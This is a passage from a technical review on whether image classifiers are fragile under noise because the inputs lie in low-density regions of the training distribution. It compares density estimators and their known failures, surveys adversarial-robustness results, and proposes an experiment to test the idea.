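For a picture, the slope becomes the singular values $s_1, \dots, s_r$ of the encoder's Jacobian, which are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the picture in perpendicular directions. The score is the sum of their logarithms:

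$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \log s_k\big(J_f(x)\big).$$

If the encoder were reversible and its features had a uniform density, the density of a picture would be proportional to the product of these factors. Features that follow a bell curve in many dimensions have a nearly uniform density because they lie almost evenly over a sphere. But an encoder discards information, so several pictures can share the same features. The even distribution then constrains only their combined contribution, and the encoder could stretch too much at one picture and too little at another. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in a fully trained JEPA these pictures are altered versions of one original, so the score still estimates the density of the original.

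*LeJEPA* (2025) proves that Gaussian features with equal spread in all directions are the best choice when the later task is unknown. This is a reason to train encoders to produce such features, but it doesn't show that existing encoders do. To rank images, Lu and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the density in feature space varies little compared with the stretching term. They treat the result as a score that may not be normalised.

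Balestriero and colleagues tested the score on artificial mixtures of bell curves in 64 to 512 dimensions, where the true density is known. The score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. On ImageNet, where the true density is unknown, they could only inspect the images with the highest and lowest scores. In bird classes, flying birds scored high and sitting birds low, and several encoders gave the same photographs extreme scores. But a flying bird usually has plain sky behind it, so it's unclear from this result whether the score reflects typical birds or plain backgrounds.

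The encoder scores also rank pictures differently from the pixel densities. When Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the diffusion model released by Guth and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, but only 0.46 with an encoder called I-JEPA. Its correlation with another encoder, DINOv2, was −0.05, which Lu and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10 pictures being smaller than those DINOv2 was built for. A study that used DINOv2 scores on CIFAR-10 could therefore reach a different conclusion about fragile images than one that used a diffusion model. The encoder score also takes a lot of computation for large pictures because, as *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes, the Jacobian is often too big to calculate its singular values exactly.

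### Dual score matching

Slopes alone may not determine a density. If the data form two separate clusters, the slopes inside each cluster determine the density's shape there, but comparing the density's height in the two clusters requires slopes in the gap between them, where there are no data to learn from.

Guth and colleagues demonstrated this in 1,000 dimensions with a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all the points lie close to one of two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126. A network trained only on the slopes got the relative density of the two spheres wrong, and the size of the error depended on its random starting values. Correcting $Z$ didn't help, because that shifts the log density of both spheres by the same amount.

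Strong noise merges separate clusters, so the missing comparison is available at high noise levels. Dual score matching trains a network to use it. The network takes a noisy picture $y$ and the noise variance $t$, and outputs an energy $U_\theta(y,t)$, which should equal $-\log p(y\mid t)$. The first training objective concerns how the energy changes with the pixels:

$$\ell_{\text{space}}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \nabla_y U_\theta(y,t) - \frac{y-x}{t}\right\rVert^2.$$

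The second concerns how the energy of a fixed noisy picture changes as the noise variance grows:

$$\ell_{\text{time}}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left(\partial_t U_\theta(y,t) - \frac{d}{2t} + \frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2}\right)^2.$$

The network doesn't receive the clean picture $x$, so it can't match these targets exactly. It minimises the squared error by giving the average target over all clean pictures that could have produced $y$, and these averages are the true derivatives of the energy.

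The time objective depends on how far $y$ is from the clean pictures that could have produced it. Noise of variance $t$ has an expected squared length of $td$. If the squared distance is greater than $td$, more noise will spread probability out to $y$, so the energy at $y$ should fall. If it is smaller, more noise will carry probability away from $y$, so the energy should rise.

The full objective adds the two parts:

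$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{t}{d}\,\ell_{\text{space}}(t) + \left(\frac{t}{d}\right)^2 \ell_{\text{time}}(t)\right].$$

The weights keep the balance between the parts the same at any pixel scale. During training, $t$ ranges from $10^{-9}$ to $10^3$, so sigma ranges from about 0.00003 to 32.

Both objectives concern only changes in energy, so training leaves one constant undetermined. The time objective links all the noise levels, so the same constant applies to each of them, and Guth and colleagues set it at the largest one. With a sigma of 32, pixel values between 0 and 1 hardly matter, and the noisy pictures follow almost exactly a bell-shaped cloud with a known average energy. They shift the energies to agree with it:

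$$U_\theta(y,t) \;\to\; U_\theta(y,t) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[U_\theta(y,t_{\max})\big] + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,t_{\max}).$$

The log density of a clean image is then $-U_\theta(x,0)$. Training took 120 hours on one GPU, compared with 32 for an ordinary denoiser, but the trained network computed the log densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds. The usual calculation with a diffusion model would take at least 3 hours and 20 minutes.

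In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) extend the method to coloured noise, which can be correlated between pixels or stronger in some pixels than in others. They replace the variance $t$ with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, train the network on how the energy changes with $\Sigma$, and set the normalizing constant where $\Sigma$ is very large. The same network can then restore blurred or partly hidden pictures and give the density of each possible restoration. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 pixels has over 8 million free entries, so they restrict the method to noise that is independent between pixels or between spatial frequencies.

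### How accurate the estimates are

Guth and colleagues' model reached 3.36 bits per dimension on the test pictures of ImageNet64, which is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 colour pixels. A raw file uses 8 bits per value, so an ideal compression scheme based on the model would shrink the average picture to 42 per cent of its raw size. The table compares this figure with others on ImageNet64.

| Model | Type | Bits per dimension | Status of the figure |
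|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | flow | 3.81 | exactly normalised |
| PixelCNN | autoregressive | 3.57 | exactly normalised |
| VDM | diffusion | 3.40 | upper bound |
| Dual score matching | energy model | 3.36 | estimate |
| TarFlow | flow | 2.99 | exactly normalised |
| stNCE with denoising | energy model | 2.94 | estimate |

Small differences in this table mean little. ImageNet64 exists in two versions, and the one with smoother pictures lowers the figure by about 0.3. The way of converting densities to probabilities can change it by another 0.1 to 0.5. An exactly normalised model also can't beat the true average for the data, but an approximately normalised one can appear to if its constant is wrong. (A wrong constant wouldn't change how the model ranks pictures.)

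The last row comes from *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, stNCE, takes a noisy image from the data, makes a disturbed copy of it at another noise level, and trains a network to tell which of the two came first. To do this, the network has to estimate the difference in log density between the two images. If the disturbance is white noise, stNCE becomes dual score matching as the disturbance shrinks to zero.

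Yu and colleagues also compared the methods on an artificial distribution with a known density, made of small bell-shaped clouds around 100 MNIST digits. Dual score matching was more accurate on this test than every other method that wasn't given the true slopes, including stNCE, so the lower figure on ImageNet64 isn't enough to tell which method is better. The test is good evidence that dual score matching can recover a density with many separate clusters, though this density is much simpler than that of photographs.

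Guth and colleagues checked whether the estimates for real photographs depend on which pictures the model trained on. They split the training data into two halves, trained a separate model on $N$ pictures from each half, and compared the two models' log densities for all $2N$ pictures. With small training sets, the estimates differed widely. At $N = 100{,}000$, they were nearly the same for every picture, although each picture was new to one of the models. Matching estimates for high-density pictures required the most training data.

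This agreement shows that the estimates have low variance, but the two models could still share a bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge, because they had the same design and training objective. They take the good average score on test pictures as a sign that the bias is small, but an average is weak evidence about individual pictures. A shared bias is a real possibility, because Lu and colleagues found that estimators assign higher density to simple images whatever they were trained on.

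The remaining disagreement was about 0.1 decibels per dimension. This unit is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of dimensions $d$. For a greyscale image with 4,096 pixels, the two densities would therefore still differ by a factor of about $10^{41}$.

### Which images have high and low densities

Even a factor of $10^{41}$ is tiny compared with the differences between pictures. Guth and colleagues calculated the log densities of 50,000 ImageNet64 test pictures in grey, and found that they span 34.4 decibels per dimension. Converting this to a ratio of densities means dividing by 10 and multiplying by the number of dimensions:

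$$\log_{10}\frac{p_{\text{highest}}}{p_{\text{lowest}}} = \frac{34.4 \times 4096}{10} \approx 14{,}090.$$

The highest density is therefore about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. As with the Labradors in foliage, low-density pictures still occur because there are vastly more possible ones, which almost exactly offsets their low density.

The ratio doesn't apply directly to stored image files. One of the example pictures has a log density of 37.0 decibels per dimension. If the density were constant within each brightness step, any value above 24.1 would give a single file a probability greater than one. The highest densities must therefore describe variations finer than a brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't record.

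The pictures with the highest densities show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of texture. A plain grey square scores 47.5 decibels per dimension, higher than any test photograph. Changing a picture's brightness hardly affects its density, but raising its contrast lowers the density. When Guth and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, the pictures with unusually high densities were greyscale. In a greyscale picture, one colour value determines the other two, so the picture can vary in far fewer ways.

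The CIFAR-10 images that Han and colleagues rank as least stable may well have a high probability density over pixels, because low contrast raises the estimate and a lack of colour probably does too. Nobody appears to have calculated the density for these images.

Yu and colleagues instead describe high-density images as having sharper contours, and low-density ones as blurrier or having regular geometric patterns. They consider this consistent with Guth and colleagues' findings, but blur and dense texture are very different. Computing the rank correlation between the two models' density estimates would be a better check than comparing images by eye.

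In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) used Guth and colleagues' model to judge artificial training pictures. Because raw values depend on the model's calibration, they replaced each one with its percentile among real photographs, which is a useful precaution when comparing groups of pictures. The percentiles stay the same if a recalibration preserves the order of the pictures, but a different estimator can still change that order.

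### Effective dimensionality

Guth and colleagues define effective dimensionality, the number of directions in which a picture can vary and remain probable, through the error of the ideal denoiser:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\rVert^2 \,\Big|\, x\Big].$$

On average, noise adds a squared error of $t$ in every direction. The denoiser can remove this error in directions where similar pictures don't vary, because any change there must be noise. In the other directions, noise looks like a real difference between pictures, so the error stays. At a sigma of 0.1, $t$ is 0.01, and noise on 4,096 pixels has an expected total squared error of about 41. If denoising reduces this to 4, the effective dimensionality is $4/0.01 = 400$.

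The dimensionality of an image's neighbourhood depends on the noise scale. Under very strong noise it falls to zero, because the whole set of natural images is small compared with the noise. Under extremely weak noise it rises to 4,096 in Guth and colleagues' model. At sigmas from about 0.00003 to 0.1, it varies between images across nearly the whole range. High-density images have lower-dimensional neighbourhoods than low-density ones, even at fairly small noise scales. Heavily textured images can vary in almost every direction even at fairly large noise scales. The values below a sigma of about 0.003 are less reliable, because such noise is smaller than one brightness step.

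The link between density and dimensionality is largely a mathematical necessity. Putting the definition into the diffusion formula gives

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,t_{\max}) + \int_0^{t_{\max}} \big(d - d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)\big)\frac{dt}{2t}.$$

The effective dimensionality of a picture, summed over all noise scales, thus determines its log density. If one picture has 2,000 fewer effective dimensions than another at every noise scale sigma between 0.003 and 0.1, that alone makes its density about $10^{3000}$ times as high. The measurements show how much pictures differ in effective dimensionality, and at which noise scales.

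Dimensionality could also make low-density pictures fragile, even with plenty of training data. In a densely textured picture, even an ideal denoiser can't separate much of the noise from the texture. If the class depends on fine texture, as it might for two similar breeds of dog, the noise could destroy the details a classifier needs.

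## Whether an estimated density shows how well the training data cover an image

The under-training hypothesis is about how well the training data cover an image, but a fitted model estimates density. Comparing densities with flip rates would be a fair test of the hypothesis if high density reliably meant good coverage. Otherwise, the comparison could show a strong correlation or none, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

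Researchers have often assumed that an estimated density shows how well the training data cover an image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety measure that goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. It involves fitting a density model to the training images and refusing to classify any new image whose density is too low, on the grounds that the classifier probably had too few examples in that region. The hypothesis about fragile images relies on nearly the same reasoning.

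### House numbers and a model of animals and vehicles

To test the idea, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They then calculated Glow's densities for pictures from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Glow had not trained on house numbers, so these pictures should have had a low density, which means many bits per dimension.

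| Pictures | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training pictures | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Pictures of a single flat colour | 0.589 |

The house numbers scored more than one bit per pixel value lower than the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Over 3,072 pixel values, that makes the density of a typical house number about $10^{990}$ times as high as that of a typical test picture. An autoregressive model and a third type, the variational autoencoder, ranked the two sets the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't correct the ranking. A model trained on the clothes in Fashion-MNIST also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothes.

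The training data have some effect. A Glow model trained on images of house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house-number images, 0.33 fewer than the model trained on CIFAR-10 needed for the same images. But the number of bits per dimension that the CIFAR-10 model needed differed by 1.08 between house-number images and CIFAR-10 test images. The kind of image therefore mattered about three times as much as whether the model had trained on similar images.

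Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in variance. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the estimated density of both datasets, as expected under this explanation.

A region can have a high density and still contain no training data. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density at the centre is about $10^{667}$ times as high as at a typical point. Yet nearly all points lie about 55 from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion lie within 50 of it. A training set drawn from this distribution would contain no examples from the region of highest density. Images of a single flat colour also seem to have a high density but no similar images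 in the training data.

Variance can't be the whole reason that the house numbers had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 pictures. Lu and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise to the house numbers, and their density fell below that of the CIFAR-10 pictures, even though the variance of their pixel values rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of about 0.006, less than two brightness steps.) The density probably fell because a model can't predict random noise from the rest of the picture. Under any model, encoding noise this strong takes at least 2.7 bits per pixel value on average, while the clean house numbers needed only 2.4 bits per pixel value. The house numbers apparently had a high density because their pixels were easy to predict from one another.

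### Rankings that hardly depend on the training set

Lu and colleagues also compared their density rankings of CIFAR-10, which put smooth pictures first, with a ranking by simplicity, measured by JPEG file size because simpler pictures compress to smaller files. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for the autoregressive model PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model, 0.73 for iGPT (another autoregressive model) and 0.58 for the encoder I-JEPA. A cruder measure of simplicity, based on the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, gave correlations from 0.49 to 0.73.

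A correlation of 0.90 means that file size accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in PixelCNN++'s ranks. The rules of JPEG compression do not depend on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so it's hard to see how this part of the ranking could measure coverage. The diffusion model is an even clearer case, because it ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures much as PixelCNN++ did despite having trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10.

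Lu and colleagues then retrained three types of model on only the lowest-density 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 training pictures, which are the busiest ones, and again on the single lowest-density picture. The table shows how closely each new ranking of the test pictures matched the ranking from the full training set. Where there are two figures, they come from two stages of training.

| Model | Before any training | Busiest 10% of pictures | A single busy picture |
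|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

A test picture of an aeroplane in an empty sky has many similar pictures in the full training set, probably very few in the busiest tenth, and none in the training set made up of a single busy picture. Yet iGPT and Glow rank it near the top in estimated density whichever of the three sets they are trained on. Because the estimate barely changes when the similar pictures are removed, it is a poor measure of how many the training set contains.

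PixelCNN++ is the exception in the last column. After training on a single picture, it ranked test pictures largely by how much they resembled that picture in colour and texture. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to these superficial features. In a sense, this is the only case in the table where density followed the training data, but similar colour and texture aren't what matter for telling a cat from a dog.

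The encoder DINOv2 is another exception on CIFAR-10, but not on larger images. On ImageNet, its ranking agreed moderately with those of the diffusion model and I-JEPA (0.54 to 0.57), and all three rankings correlated with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66.

Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why training on one busy picture produces a ranking that puts plain pictures first. One possibility is that the thousand or so pixels in a single picture are enough for a model to learn that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, a rule that plain pictures fit best. The rule also holds for photographs in general, so the ranking could still be a correct estimate of density, even though it doesn't depend much on which pictures the training set contains.

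However, these correlations summarise 10,000 pictures, and they would still be about 0.99 if 1 per cent of the pictures moved to random places in the ranking. A hundred test pictures with unusually poor coverage could therefore have much lower densities without visibly changing the table. Density may contain some information about coverage, but the much larger effect of simplicity would hide it.

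### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better density models wouldn't solve the problem, because even the true density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data.

A single pixel shows how density depends on the coordinate used to describe brightness. Suppose the pixel's stored brightness $v$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2v$, so light values are more common than dark ones. Image files store roughly the square root of the amount of light, so $v^2$ roughly measures the light itself. The density in a new coordinate is the old density divided by the slope of the map. For $v^2$ the slope is $2v$, so the density is $2v/(2v) = 1$ everywhere. For $v^3$ the slope is $3v^2$, so the density is $2v/(3v^2) = 2/(3v)$, which is highest for dark pixels.

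| Coordinate | Density at a dark pixel ($v=0.1$) | Density at a light pixel ($v=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| $v^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v^3$ | 6.7 | 0.83 |

The light pixel has eight times the density of the dark one in the first row, the same density in the second and an eighth of the density in the third. The data are the same in every row. If 32 of 1,000 training pictures have a brightness between 0.79 and 0.81, the same 32 pictures lie between $0.79^3$ and $0.81^3$ after cubing, and only the width of the interval has changed.

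Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works for any ranking. Let $p$ be a positive density and $s$ any continuous score that stays above some positive number. The new coordinate

$$z = \int_0^{x} \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

has slope $p(x)/s(x)$, so the density at the new point is $p(x)$ divided by $p(x)/s(x)$, which is $s(x)$. With many dimensions, it is enough to change one of them in this way. They also show that fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, a reversible map can leave the distribution exactly as it was and still swap the densities of any two chosen points.

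Their other example uses ordinary colour values and no change of coordinates. Almost all pixels in an artificial picture are nearly black and spread over a cube of colours with sides of 10 steps. About one in 1,000 is white and falls in a cube with sides of one step. The white pixels have a thousandth of the probability in a thousandth of the volume, so they have the same density as the black ones. A density test therefore can't single them out, although anyone looking at the picture would see them as unusual. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the result requires $1/1001$.) A rare kind of photograph that varies very little could have a high density for the same reason.

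The argument is a little weaker for fragile images. Le Lan and Dinh require a method to give the same answer in all coordinates when data are unlimited, but the under-training view is about limited data. Pixel coordinates also have a special role, because the noise has the same sigma for every pixel value only in those coordinates. But there is no similar reason to measure coverage in pixel coordinates. Moving a dog three pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values, yet a network may treat the two pictures almost alike. Coverage depends on how much of what the network learns from one picture carries over to another, and a density over pixels contains no information about that.

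### The clean picture and its noisy copy

The density of a clean image is also easy to confuse with that of its noisy copies. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) measured both on the CIFAR-10 test set with an autoregressive model. The noise changed each colour value by a whole number of brightness steps drawn uniformly from −8 to 8, a standard deviation of about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

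Only 175 of the 10,000 clean pictures needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. By this measure, the noise moved nearly the whole test set into a region where training pictures are very rare. But a ResNet classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 87.3 per cent.

Most of the change in density comes from the noise, which affects a noisy copy's density more than the picture does. The noise has 17 equally likely values, which no model can predict and which take $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits to record. Apart from values cut off at black or white, a noisy copy therefore needs at least 4.1 bits per dimension on average, however common the clean picture is, while the average clean picture needed 3.0.

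The attacks in the same work show that an altered picture's density has little to do with errors. Song and colleagues could detect random noise especially well by its low density, while pictures altered by DeepFool and CW, two attacks that make smaller changes, had densities closer to normal. Yet at the same limit of 8 steps, the classifier's accuracy was 87 per cent under random noise, 6 per cent under DeepFool and 0 per cent under CW.

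PixelDefend tries to reverse the loss of density by changing each pixel value of a suspicious picture, within a limit, to the most probable value under the density model. For the ordinary ResNet, this raised accuracy from 76 to 84 per cent under the strongest random noise, of up to 16 steps, but lowered it from 87 to 83 per cent under noise of up to 8 steps. Moving a picture to a denser region can therefore help, but the procedure also removes real detail, and under weak noise this loss seems to outweigh the gain.

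Song and colleagues argue that steadiness under random noise comes from the design of the networks, not from the data. To show this, they constructed a classifier that does the opposite. It first checks a picture's density. If the picture needs less than 4.5 bits per dimension, the classifier gives the ResNet's label, and otherwise it picks one of the ten labels at random. On clean pictures, its accuracy is about

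$$0.920 \times 0.9825 + 0.10 \times 0.0175 \approx 90.6\%,$$

almost as good as the original. On noisy pictures, where 98.74 per cent exceed the threshold, it is

$$0.873 \times 0.0126 + 0.10 \times 0.9874 \approx 11.0\%.$$

Accuracy on clean pictures alone can't rule out such a classifier, though nobody would build one for practical use. The training data barely constrain the labels in low-density regions, so a classifier could assign any label there. Real networks still mostly extend the right label into those regions. Since a lack of data allows errors but doesn't guarantee them, the hypothesis needs to explain why a network extends the right label around one clean picture but not around another.

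### Textured pictures may be steadier

Predictions could even be more stable for low-density images. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with the lowest density over pixels are full of texture, and Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) report in *OTI* that textured pictures resist adversarial attacks better than plain ones. Their measure, object texture intensity, adds up the changes in brightness at each pixel of the main object and divides by the size of the picture, so a large object with strong texture scores higher than a small or faint one.

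They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures by this measure and attacked them with perturbations of up to about 0.04 per pixel value. These were transfer attacks, computed on one network and tested on others. On average, the success rate was about 13 percentage points higher for the lowest-scoring tenth of pictures than for randomly chosen ones. The area of the object alone generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole picture, but both did better than chance.

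Part of this difference may come from pictures that the network mislabels even without an attack, since Liang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong final label as a successful attack. Small, faint objects are harder to recognise. Another of their experiments partly addresses this objection. Two attacks that search for a small change that alters the label needed smaller perturbations for pictures with low scores, as one would expect if those pictures lie closer to the decision boundary.

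Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, sharpened each picture slightly before the attack, which changes its texture by exaggerating the differences between neighbouring pixels. This lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks by 12.7 per cent and that of targeted attacks from 10.7 to 4.1 per cent, with little effect on clean accuracy. Sharpening almost certainly lowers a picture's density over pixels, because it makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict from one another. It therefore probably made the same picture both lower in density and harder to attack.

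These findings suggest that the correlation could be the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Guth and colleagues found that the highest-density pictures show small objects on blank backgrounds, much like the pictures that Liang and colleagues found easiest to attack.

That the pattern holds for random noise is inferred rather than measured. The inference is supported by geometry, since a picture closer to the boundary should flip more often at a given sigma if the boundary is roughly flat. The least stable pictures in Han and colleagues' ranking under Gaussian noise also had low contrast between object and background. But sharpening may work against attacks for a reason that doesn't apply to random noise. Liang and Pun averaged the attacks on ten networks and found that the result partly cancels a picture's own fine detail. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.2 in magnitude,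 compared with a typical 0.003 for unrelated directions in a picture with 150,528 pixel values. Sharpening adds back the kind of detail that these attacks remove, whereas random noise has no preferred direction. Noise can also hide fine texture that a class depends on.

I think the correlation between pixel density and flip rate probably has the opposite sign for many pictures under weak noise, mainly because noise easily hides faint objects. If rare kinds of picture are also fragile, the two effects would offset each other. A study could then find almost no correlation even though a shortage of training examples makes some pictures fragile.

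### Correcting for simplicity

In 2020, Serrà and co-workers proposed removing the effect of simplicity by adjusting a model's density for the length of the compressed image, so that an image scores well only if it is more probable than expected from its simplicity. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this correction on the CIFAR-10 test set, with Glow as the model and JPEG as the compressor. The corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with the uncorrected ranking of PixelCNN++.

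This result is surprising because the correction was meant to cancel the effect of simplicity. It may have removed only part of that effect, since JPEG discards fine detail and file sizes could therefore vary less than the model's own code lengths. The correction may also have had the wrong sign. Lu and colleagues don't write out the formula, but their JPEG score is the negative of the file length, so adding it to the log density would strengthen the preference for simple pictures. Their result is good evidence that this particular correction failed, but weaker evidence against corrections in general.

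A study of fragile images could instead compare pictures with similar file sizes, or predict density from file size and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted densities. That difference would be unrelated to file size, but it could still reflect other simple properties that JPEG file size doesn't capture, such as the lack of colour that gives greyscale pictures a high density. It therefore wouldn't necessarily measure how well the training data cover an image.

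Another correction divides the density by that of a second, broader distribution. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the house-number results, changing the training set from CIFAR-10 to house numbers reduced the bits needed to encode a house number by 0.33 per dimension. Comparing the two models on the same picture removes much of the advantage that house numbers get from being plain. The second distribution is hard to choose, because every choice is a guess about what counts as unusual. Dividing the density for animal photographs by the density for photographs in general would measure how animal-like a picture is, which may be unrelated to how many training examples help to classify it.

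### Densities within a class and over features

Comparing pictures only within their own class removes differences between classes, such as between aeroplanes in empty skies and frogs in grass, but pictures in the same class still differ in background. Lu and colleagues ranked only the eagles in ImageNet, using the diffusion model, I-JEPA and DINOv2, and all three rankings ran from the cleanest pictures to the most cluttered. An eagle among branches therefore raises the same problem as the Labrador in foliage.

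Density over a classifier's features should do better here, since the features may already ignore the background. It seems to solve the problem with house numbers. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, reduced each image to 640 features, and fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class. The house number had the lower density in about 97 per cent of random pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 test image. The figure was 90 per cent for CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs from other classes.

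However, telling house numbers from photographs of animals is much easier than finding the photographs within one test set that the training data cover thinly. A single cloud per class is also a coarse description. If photographs of otterhounds have features near the centre of the dog cloud, they get a high density whether the training set contains 20 of them or 2,000.

Ambiguity can also cause low feature density, as in the earlier example of two well-separated bell curves. Training a classifier pulls the features of different classes apart, so the features of a dog that looks half like a cat will tend to fall in the nearly empty space between the two classes. Feature density may therefore correlate well with fragility, but the correlation would be weak evidence for under-training unless one compared pictures with equal margins.

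### Density as a count of evidence

A density alone can't show whether data are scarce, because it doesn't depend on the size of the training set. With the same density, a region might contain five training examples or five million. Carlotti and colleagues therefore multiply the density by the number of training examples and use the result as the amount of evidence for a prediction. The same reasoning applies in the toy case of a classifier that counts its neighbours.

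Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary classifier gives class $k$, let $n$ be the number of training examples and $\hat p(x)$ the estimated density. With $K$ classes, the adjusted probability is

$$\frac{\alpha + N(x)\,q_k(x)}{K\alpha + N(x)}, \qquad N(x) = n\,\hat p(x),$$

where $\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary examples of each class. Suppose that there are ten classes, $\alpha$ is 1, and the classifier is 90 per cent sure that a picture shows a cat. With evidence worth 1,000 examples, the adjusted probability is 89 per cent. With 10 examples it is 50 per cent, and with a tenth of an example it is 11 per cent, barely more than a random guess.

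This is a sensible way to reduce confidence in unfamiliar regions, and it nearly turns density into a measure of coverage. But $N(x)$ isn't really a number of pictures, because the formula leaves out the volume of the neighbourhood. This omission matters because the features have no natural units. Doubling the scale of all 640 features divides the density by $2^{640}$, or about $10^{193}$, without changing which pictures are similar. Multiplying by $n$ doesn't change the ranking of pictures, since it raises the evidence for all of them by the same factor.

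The method also has no effect on flips, because it adds the same $\alpha$ to every class and so leaves the most probable class unchanged. Carlotti and colleagues found 94.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without the density. They tested whether the adjusted confidence matches how often the network is right and whether it drops on unfamiliar pictures, not whether predictions with little evidence are less stable under noise. Their evidence count could still be useful for studying fragile images, as a score to compare with flip rates, if researchers first check it against the actual number of similar training pictures.

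## How to test the hypothesis, and what partial tests have found

No published study appears to have measured both density and flip rate under random noise on the same natural images, though a small one could easily have been missed. It is therefore still unknown whether fragile images lie in low-density regions.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Sun and Li (2022) state the hypothesis about clean pictures more explicitly than the survey by Xiong and colleagues. They found that some pictures fool several networks once a little Gaussian noise is added, and that attacks computed on these pictures transfer unusually well between networks. They hypothesise that these pictures lie in low-density regions of the true distribution, where networks are not well trained.

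The boundary view explains this observation at least as well, since it predicts that some pictures will be fragile for nearly every network. The under-training view can still explain it if the networks were trained on the same pictures and therefore share the same accidental boundary errors.

### Choosing the pictures and training the networks

A correlational test needs held-out pictures with reliable labels. The CIFAR-10 test set is a good choice because Peterson and colleagues collected many human labels for each of its 10,000 pictures, so researchers can see which pictures people disagree about.

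The test also needs several networks trained on different data. One way is to split the 50,000 training pictures into five separate sets of 10,000 and train a network on each, so that the quirks of one set don't affect the other networks. Networks trained on so few pictures are less accurate, so the researchers should also train some on the full set and check whether the same pictures are fragile for those networks.

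For each network, the main analysis should use the pictures that it labels correctly without noise. Keeping only the pictures that all five networks label correctly would discard many of those the test is meant to find. In the toy model of a misplaced boundary, 6.7 per cent of retrained networks mislabel a picture with 25 nearby training examples, so requiring five correct labels would remove about 29 per cent of such pictures and almost none of the well-covered ones.

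The researchers then measure flip rates at several noise strengths, such as sigmas of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, with 1,000 noisy copies per picture at each strength. That makes 30 million copies per network. Han and colleagues reported a speed of about 400 copies a second for their CIFAR-10 network, and at that speed the measurement takes 20 hours on one graphics processor.

### Measuring density and distance

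The density estimates should come from models that are separate from the classifiers and were not trained on the test pictures. The code and trained models that Guth and colleagues released make pixel densities fairly easy to compute. However, their main model is for ImageNet64, so CIFAR-10 needs its own model.

Changes too small to see can greatly alter the density a model assigns to an image. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) changed pixel values by one brightness step, up or down, and found that this sharply lowered the density under standard models. The drop was large enough to undermine or even cancel the gains that recent density models had made. Two pictures that look equally ordinary could therefore get different densities if they were resized or compressed differently.

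One remedy is to compare the average log densities of slightly noisy copies of the pictures instead of the densities of the clean files. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness steps, hides most single-step differences. Guth and colleagues' network can score such copies directly because it takes the noise variance as an input. These scores give a second ranking of the pictures, and a result that holds only for the clean files would be suspicious.

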